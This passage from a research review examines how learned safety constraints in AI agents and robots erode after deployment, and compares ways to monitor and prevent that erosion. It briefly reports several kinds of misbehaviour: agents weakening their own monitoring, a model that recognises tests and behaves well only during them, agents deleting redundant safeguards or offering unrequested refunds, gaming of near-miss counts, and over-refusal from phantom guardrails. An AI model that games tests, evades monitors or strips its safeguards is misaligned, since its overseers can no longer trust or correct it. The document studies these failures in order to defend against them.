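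The stronger guarantee can slow detection. If the rate doubles at the start, the gambler needs about 770 probes to reach 20 units. If the rate doubles only after 5,000 normal probes, the gambler has lost nearly everything by then and needs about 4,800 more probes. A long safe period, when a learned constraint is likely to loosen, therefore makes this simple monitor slower to detect erosion.

Liu and colleagues solve most of this problem by dividing the starting money among many gamblers who start at different times. The one who starts just after the change has lost no money during the safe period. They tested the method on a stream of 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. They also prove that any monitor with this guarantee must have some slowdown, but that the slowdown can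 be as small as the logarithm of the length of the safe period.

### When the true answers are late or missing

These methods require labels showing which decisions were wrong. In use, those labels often have to come from an expert, who may take weeks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of expert labels needed by using another model to fill in the missing ones and then correcting that model's bias. For the robot, suppose the model labels 3 per cent of 1,500 unlabelled passes as unsafe. On 100 passes that experts have also labelled, the model marks 2 as unsafe and the experts mark 4. The monitor adds the difference of two percentage points and estimates that 5 per cent are unsafe.

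In a test of this monitor, a small language model answered questions from standard benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 without. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, while a version that used only the known answers raised it at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the missing answers, the alarm came at step 450 on average.

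The improvement is modest, and the monitor still took more than 200 steps to confirm a violation. The default settings were also lenient, allowing up to a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm. A larger problem for detecting slow loosening is that the monitor tracks the average error since the start. If a constraint has a false-admission rate of 1 per cent for a year and 2 per cent afterwards, the average will take another year to reach 1.5 per cent. Engineers using such a monitor on a long-running system should therefore restart the average periodically and allow for the extra false alarms.

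Late labels only delay detection further, but a monitor that has no labels must rely on assumptions. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm for models that adjust themselves to new inputs without labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that label-free methods make assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and that these are difficult to check. In their image experiment, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600 and their own monitor responded at about step 760, but the label-free monitor raised no alarm before the experiment ended.

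Monitoring only the inputs also avoids the need for labels, and it can warn engineers that conditions have changed. But the change may be harmless, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) stresses that harmless shifts should not trigger expensive interventions. Input monitoring can also miss erosion entirely. If the robot encounters the same people in the same aisles while its constraint loosens, the inputs do not change. Labels are not always available either, since engineers never see what a blocked action would have done. Probes are valuable partly because engineers know the correct answers in advance.

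### Signs that come before an accident

Many other signals might give an earlier warning. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a sensible standard for language models in long conversations. A signal counts as an early warning only if it raises an alarm before measured accuracy does, stays within its specified false-alarm rate, and does both in more than one model.

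The most direct signal is the share of formerly blocked actions that the constraint now permits. Engineers save the actions that the first version blocked and run them through each new version. If the new version permits 300 of 10,000 saved actions, experts can judge a random 100 of those 300. If they find 12 unsafe, about 36 of the 300 are probably new false admissions and the rest are justified relaxation. Without this review, engineers could easily overestimate or underestimate the erosion. The saved actions also include only those the robot proposed in the past, so this test provides little information about new behavior.

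Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so counting them allows a change to be detected sooner. If the robot normally has a near miss in 0.5 per cent of passes, a CUSUM would detect a doubling after about 2,600 passes rather than 130,000. But the count depends on who reports near misses and how. Staff who get used to fast passes may stop reporting them. If managers reward a low count, staff have a reason to report fewer, and a robot whose reward includes the count could learn to pass people where its sensors register them poorly.

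*Distance to the boundary*, such as the braking room in the SafeOpt example, provides information on every pass, but engineers should measure it in centimetres or with a frozen early version of the constraint. If they use the current constraint's danger score, erosion will make every pass look safer, because the estimated danger falls as the real margin shrinks.

Human overrides are the hardest signal to interpret. A person who corrects the system less often may be seeing fewer mistakes or may have stopped looking. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, studied doctors' edits to clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco. After a known model update, doctors less often restructured the notes or removed unnecessary text. Rheumatologists who used the system said that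 the notes had improved, which supports the first explanation. The edits alone could also have reflected *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An operator can distinguish the two explanations by planting a few known mistakes and checking how many of them people catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

The same study addresses dangers that nobody anticipated. Its monitors use past data to guess what has changed, then bet on that guess when the next observation arrives. They detected the update to the notes faster than monitors with a fixed measure. Some also described in words what had changed, which the hospital's operations team found more useful. Product updates in this field are often unannounced, so monitoring may be a hospital's only way to learn that its system has changed.

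Signals from inside a neural network could give early warning because they might change before behaviour does. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested one such signal, a measure of how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. When the researchers trained a small model in three harmful ways, a monitor that responded to changes in either direction detected all three within 60 steps. The conventional version responds only to a fall, so it missed the damage from duplicated training data, which made the measure rise. Neither version detected damage usefully earlier than a simple test of the model's prediction error on a fixed text, and the planned monitor also raised false alarms on healthy models. For now, a fixed set of probes seems the better choice.

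### Tests that expire

Evaluators usually test an AI model before release and assume that people will use the same model afterwards. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), Fazl Barez argues that this assumption fails if the model's weights keep changing in use, because the test report then describes a system that no longer exists.

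Barez imagines a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for good reasons, such as authorised security work. The assistant learns that an objection usually means the request was legitimate, so it refuses less and less often. Nobody has attacked it, but someone with bad intentions can now get help by objecting too.

Barez warns that if a system is tested more often to detect loosening, the tests could become part of what it learns from. It might learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Testing a copy with learning switched off would keep the test out of the training data, but would not help if the system had already learned from ordinary use to be more careful with formal, systematic questions.

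The argument rests on invented scenarios, and Barez says that large-scale learning of this kind has not yet reached the leading models. Wilf-Townsend (2025) described continual learning as a hurdle that AI tools had not yet overcome. Barez limits the argument to changes in the weights, reasoning that a harmful stored document can simply be deleted. The experiments with agents' notes suggest that this scope is too narrow. A harmful note is easy to delete only once someone has found it, and each note may look harmless on its own.

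Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, cover memory and long conversations as well as weights. They say evaluators should ideally test a system after every change, but that this is impossible when each user's copy learns separately. A million users with one update each per day and 400 test cases per update would require 400 million tests a day. Monitors set up at release can't fully replace this testing, because they may miss kinds of failure that develop later.

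One proposal is for evaluators to let copies of the system learn from many simulated users before release, pausing the learning at regular intervals to test each copy. The results would show how the system can end up, and evaluators could use them to train a second model to predict which real users' histories are likely to erode its constraints. If 1 per cent of histories lead to a badly eroded system, a set of 300 simulated histories would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

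That calculation assumes that simulated users resemble real ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss two deeper obstacles. Tiny differences in experience might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulations never reach. No number of good histories can rule out a danger, although one bad history is enough to prove it exists. Evaluators would need long histories as well as many of them, since the customer-service agent was stable for 60 rounds before it suddenly began to offer unrequested refunds.

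Most of what evaluators published about re-testing in 2025 and 2026 consists of such proposals. Barez suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state and automatically re-evaluating it when it exceeds those limits, but does not say how to measure the distance. Xie suggests that an alarm should lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature, and that old guarantees may have to lapse until they are re-established. Gasser and colleagues describe a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped and lacks validated methods and even shared terms. Developers have mainly described tests of individual releases, as OpenAI did after the sycophancy update, and those tests do not cover what a user's own agent learns between releases.

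## Which designs prevent erosion, and what do they cost?

Monitoring finds a loosened constraint only after the system has started to use it. Engineers can also try to prevent the loosening by holding part of the system fixed while the rest keeps learning. A permanent danger buffer keeps part of the training data fixed, and several remedies from adaptive control limit the values the parameters can take. Other designs hold fixed a region of the policy, the weights that mattered in earlier tasks, a rule stored outside the learner, or the direction in which a constraint may change without review.

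### A certified region of the policy

*SafeAdapt* starts with a neural network that behaves safely on one task. It calculates how far each weight can move before a dangerous action could become the network's first choice, and keeps the weights within those limits during all later training.

The engineer has to supply a function that labels an action in a given state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. In every state with at least one unsafe action, the network must rank a safe action first. Rankings change abruptly, which makes them hard to optimise, so the method uses a stricter condition that varies smoothly. If no state has more than *M* safe actions, it is enough that the safe actions in each state together have more than *M*/(1 + *M*) of the total probability. With two safe actions, that is more than two-thirds, so at least one of them has more than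 a third, while all the unsafe actions together have less than a third.

The algorithm next looks for the largest box around the original weights θ⁰ in which this condition provably holds:

$$\theta^0_i-\alpha_i\ \le\ \theta_i\ \le\ \theta^0_i+\alpha_i$$

To prove that the network stays safe on the old task, the algorithm passes the possible range of every weight through the network layer by layer to bound its outputs. After each training step on a new task, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. The guarantee therefore holds after any number of updates and under any reward, so small losses of safety on the old task cannot add up.

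The main test was Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes. The agent learned one map and then trained on another with the holes in different places. After ordinary training, it still chose safely in 88 per cent of the dangerous states on the old map, but its route across that map was unsafe in nine runs out of ten. With *SafeAdapt*, it always chose safely on the old map. Both versions always reached the goal on the new map. On a larger grid of 64 squares, the *SafeAdapt* agent stayed safe on the old map but reached the new goal only 88 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary training.

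The test problems are tiny. In deeper networks the bounds get looser, which shrinks the certified region, and that region may not contain a good policy for the new task. The proof also requires a finite set of states and an agent that always takes its highest-ranked action. It covers only the old task, so the agent still has to fall into new holes to learn where they are.

The labelling function is a bigger obstacle for a learned constraint. An engineer who can label every dangerous action correctly has little need to learn the constraint. If a learned classifier supplies the labels, *SafeAdapt* will preserve its mistakes along with its correct labels. The method could stop the warehouse robot from forgetting dangers that experts have labelled, but it could not protect the robot at a blind corner they missed.

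### Weights that mattered before

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) needs no list of dangers. It adds a penalty to the training loss for changing weights that were important in an earlier task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{k}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here θ* denotes the weights at the end of the old task, and *k* sets the strength of the protection. A weight's importance *F* measures how strongly a small change in it would alter the probabilities of the actions the agent took in that task. With *k* at 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.2 if its importance is 10, but only 0.002 if its importance is 0.1. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, whereas *SafeAdapt* keeps every weight inside its box regardless of the reward.

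Coursey and colleagues compared up to eight methods on the damaged running robots and the robot arm with the coffee mug. The table shows five of them. Forgetting is the share of the performance gained by learning a task that the agent has lost when the task returns. Cost measures speeding for the runners and tipping the mug for the arm.

| Method | Two-legged runner: forgetting | Cost | Four-legged runner: forgetting | Cost | Arm: forgetting | Cost |
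|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no protection) | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.006 | 11,209 | 0.510 | 126,259 |
| CPO (safety constraint, no EWC) | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 | 0.070 | 25,014 |

Adding EWC to PPO reduced forgetting on the four-legged runner and the arm, but safety violations rose on both. The increases are small compared with the variation between the five training runs, so EWC may not have made the agents less safe. Still, less forgetting did not lead to fewer violations, probably because PPO had never learned to obey the speed limit and EWC preserved its speeding.

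Cost-Fisher EWC gives less protection to weights that were important in high-cost steps, so that the agent can forget unsafe habits. This did not reliably reduce violations either, presumably because weaker protection lets the agent change its habits but gives it no incentive to do so.

Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. It had the lowest cost of all the methods tested on each runner, but Coursey and colleagues did not test the same reward without EWC, so it is unclear how much protecting the weights contributed. They also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of the reward, and the published results match those of plain EWC to the last digit. The added term probably had no effect, because the training algorithm treats a measured cost as a fixed number, which doesn't indicate how to change the weights.

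### A rule the learner cannot rewrite

Agents built on language models can lose a written rule when they summarise their work, or decide that the rule no longer applies. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. Storing the rule where the agent cannot edit it therefore seems sensible.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* proposes a scheme called Constraint State Governance, which turns each critical rule into a digitally signed record. The record holds a fingerprint of the original wording, a test that a program can run, the situations where the rule applies, its priority, an expiry date and a version number. Before any critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data outside the company, a separate program checks that

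- the agent is working from the current version of the rules;
- someone has given it authority for this action;
- no sensitive information would pass through a forbidden channel;
- the action passes the test in every active rule;
- the agent has supplied any evidence that the rules require.

The program then logs its decision so that any later tampering is detectable. If an agent with access only to the login module tries to delete a failing test, the program blocks the deletion, no matter how the agent has summarised its instructions.

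During training, the scheme also gives no reward for usefulness when a run breaks a rule, so the agent can't compensate for a leak with a better answer. If a rule proves vague or too strict, the learner can only propose a change, which needs approval like any other critical action.

A short proof shows that every critical action the system carries out has passed all these checks. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or produce two records with the same fingerprint, that every critical action goes through the program, and that each rule's test recognises every violation. The last two assumptions are the hardest to meet, because a command can have side effects missing from its description, and an instruction like "be careful with this data" has no obvious test. The paper acknowledges both problems and recommends sending uncertain cases to a human or running them in isolation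 first.

In the paper's test on recorded runs, checking messages and memory as well as final answers cut the share of runs with forbidden information in agents' messages from 69 to 3 per cent. The share with forbidden information in the agents' shared memory fell from 47 to 3 per cent. Because the runs were recorded, the agents couldn't react to the checks. A live agent that received a message with a name removed might ask for the name again, find another route to it or fail the task.

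On the study's runs held back for testing, the strictest version let no forbidden information through, but it also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A version with different rules for different channels and kinds of information kept everything that was permitted and had a forbidden exposure rate of 1.7 per cent. Someone has to define those kinds of information before such a system can work.

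### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

A less restrictive approach, *asymmetric updating*, lets the system tighten a constraint automatically, but loosening it requires new evidence or a person's consent, or lasts only until an expiry date.

*ActGov* (2026) applies this to the rules that govern an agent's tool use. A language model revises the rules after failures and is instructed to use evidence from attacks only to restrict the agent's authority, not to create new permissions. Rules that forbid an action or require approval override rules that allow it, and rules that allow actions must be narrow exceptions.

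*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the asymmetry into a formula for the danger threshold:

$$\tau_t=\tau_0-k\,\max(0,\ \rho_t-1)$$

The ratio ρ compares how fast conditions are expected to change with how fast the agent can adapt. With a normal threshold τ₀ of 0.08 and a *k* of 0.03, the threshold falls to 0.05 when conditions are expected to change twice as fast as the agent can adapt. It can recover afterwards but never exceed 0.08. The paper's safety result requires a cost estimate that ranks actions correctly, so a tighter threshold does not protect against a danger that the estimate misses.

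SafeCoEvo (Cheng and colleagues) requires evidence from several episodes before the system changes how its agents interpret safety warnings, so a single false alarm or missed danger is not enough. This protects the system from overreacting, but an asymmetric rule would tighten after the first missed danger.

A system becomes more restricted when a permission expires, but less restricted when a prohibition does. Constraint State Governance puts expiry dates on both its rules and its grants of authority, so somebody has to renew the prohibitions in time. In TVSafeOpt, only permissions expire, because old measurements gradually stop certifying settings as safe.

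The evidence for loosening should also be new. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) rules out reusing the scores that guided an update's development as confirmation that it works. The amount of new evidence needed depends on the danger. Suppose a warehouse can tolerate 1 accident in 1,000 trials, and its engineers know that no single update more than doubles the risk. Before each loosening, they need evidence that the current risk is at most 1 in 2,000, which takes 6,000 trials without an accident by the rule of three. A constraint with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would pass this test 94 per cent of the time, and one as dangerous as the seventh stage of the ratchet would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. This method requires six times as many trials per stage as the ratchet, and it relies on an assumption about the effect of each update that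 may be hard to justify.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) studies how self-improving agents can lose redundant safeguards even when every revision has to pass a strict acceptance test. If two safeguards block the same harmful action, the agent can delete either one without changing the test result. The test would detect the deletion of the second, but by then the system already depends on a single safeguard, as the Shuttle did once its backup O-ring had become unreliable. One of the paper's alternatives restores the previous version's safety text after every revision, so the agent can't shorten it.

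### When the fixed rule is wrong

The strongest objection to all these designs is that the world changes. A rule that was right last year may now permit something dangerous or forbid something safe, and protecting it from revision keeps the error in place. Even a correct new rule may come too late if the agent needs time to learn to follow it.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) makes this case and proposes LILAC+, which forecasts how conditions will change and adjusts the limits in advance, for example by requiring larger gaps between cars in denser traffic. It tightens the limits further if it forecasts change faster than the agent can adapt. It also divides what is left of a total safety budget among the remaining steps. With 10 units left for 100 steps, each step may use 0.1, or less if the forecast is risky.

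In the test, a simulated car had to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise varied. The car averaged 165 violations without constraints, 4.8 with fixed constraints and 1.6 with LILAC+. Its reward was 178, 119 and 110 respectively. Fixed constraints achieved 98 per cent of the reduction in violations that LILAC+ did, even though the test was designed to expose their weakness. LILAC+ removed two-thirds of the remaining violations, for 8 per cent less reward. It also read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car can't do.

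A second method, described in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), infers the conditions from the first moments of each drive. It forecasts the next conditions, allows for errors in that forecast, and cautiously predicts the future distance to other cars. A filter then tests possible manoeuvres in a simple model and rejects those that could bring the car too close. If none is acceptable, the car does something conservative, such as braking in its lane. The table shows how much each part contributed when conditions had a 30 per cent chance of changing between drives.

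| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on current conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast, no allowance for its errors | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Adding the forecast alone improved little on the constraint based on current conditions. Most of the improvement came from allowing for the forecast's errors, which suggests that knowing how wrong a prediction might be matters more than the prediction itself. With the full method, the car drove closest to others but collided least, so an engineer who monitored only distance would have mistaken the change for erosion.

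The method also reduced collisions on road layouts it had not trained on, by 92 per cent at an intersection and 96 per cent on a racetrack. The paper reports 97 per cent for an unfamiliar motorway and 87 per cent for the original merging task. These two results may be swapped, since the figures listed for the motorway equal the average of the paper's detailed merging results. The reductions are large either way, but each comes from a simulator and three training runs per algorithm.

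Both methods depend on correct forecasts. The second assumes that conditions stay constant during each drive and follow a pattern from one drive to the next. Tomashevskiy tested more frequent changes than the agents had trained on, but not a kind of change that could not have been predicted from past data. After a sudden oil spill, a forecast based on yesterday's traffic could give high confidence to the wrong limit.

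Both methods keep collision avoidance as a fixed goal, so the results suggest choosing carefully what to fix rather than fixing nothing. If a warehouse fixes its robot's top speed at 0.93 metres per second, the robot can stop within 40 centimetres on the old floor but needs 62 centimetres on a smoother floor that halves its braking rate. If the warehouse instead fixes the maximum stopping distance at 40 centimetres, the robot's top speed falls to 0.72 metres per second on the smoother floor, provided that the robot notices the change in braking. The robot's estimate of its braking rate can also drift and needs fresh measurements, but engineers can check it in an empty aisle.

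### Comparing the costs

The effect on performance varied widely in these tests. The forecast method's car earned more reward than an unconstrained one, perhaps because collisions end a drive early. LILAC+ earned 38 per cent less reward than its unconstrained agent, while Safe EWC's robot arm completed 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 88 per cent for plain EWC. The tasks are too different to rank the designs, but protection seems to reduce performance least where safe behaviour also helps with the task.

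A protected system can also stop learning. If a filter replaces every unsafe action with the same fallback, the learner can't tell which of its proposals were nearly safe. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, a filter of this kind kept a simulated quadrotor at a return of 17.5, while the paper's own method, AutoSafe, reached 740.8. AutoSafe blends the learner's action with the fallback, and gives the fallback the share

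$$w=\frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

where *m* is the safety margin, from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its edge. The learner can adjust *p* to earn more reward. Halfway to the edge, raising *p* from 1 to 5 cuts the fallback's share from 38 to 8 per cent. At the edge, its share is always 100 per cent, so no amount of reward can remove the protection there.

AutoSafe had no violations in any of the four simulated tasks. Another method, AdaLam, tuned the blend for reward alone and averaged about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor task, although its results varied greatly between runs. So letting reward move part of a boundary may be harmless if a fixed safeguard backs it up. But AutoSafe needs a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe using a model of the machine, and they rarely have one for an agent that reads email.

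Stalled learning may be hard to avoid in the very long run. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that accepts or rejects each change to a system's parameters. As with repeated approval tests, the gate's errors keep adding up unless its error rate falls fast enough. But if the gate becomes so strict that it stops accepting good changes, the system stops improving. The paper identifies cases where a gate can limit its errors without ending improvement, and others where this is provably impossible. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests strict gates for high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants as a practical compromise.

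Asymmetric updating typically leads to over-refusal, because false alarms tighten the constraint and little loosens it again. If each false alarm blocks 1 per cent of the remaining safe actions, 37 per cent are left after 100 alarms. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) examines self-improving agents that add safeguards against failures that never happened. It also cites OR-Bench, which tests models on harmless requests that look harmful. Safety and helpfulness traded off closely across the models tested, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A correlation across existing models does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, and one of the small agents trained by Mao and colleagues improved in both safety and helpfulness.

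Human labour is the least measured of these costs. People have to label dangerous states for *SafeAdapt*, turn rules into tests for Constraint State Governance, and review each loosening under asymmetric updating. In the earlier example, experts judged 100 of the actions that a new version had started to permit. At two minutes per action, this would take about 1,200 hours a year with nightly updates, or 170 with weekly ones. Weekly reviews might also be more careful, since the testers of Claude Code caught fewer dangerous commands as approval requests accumulated. However, a false block could then last up to a week.
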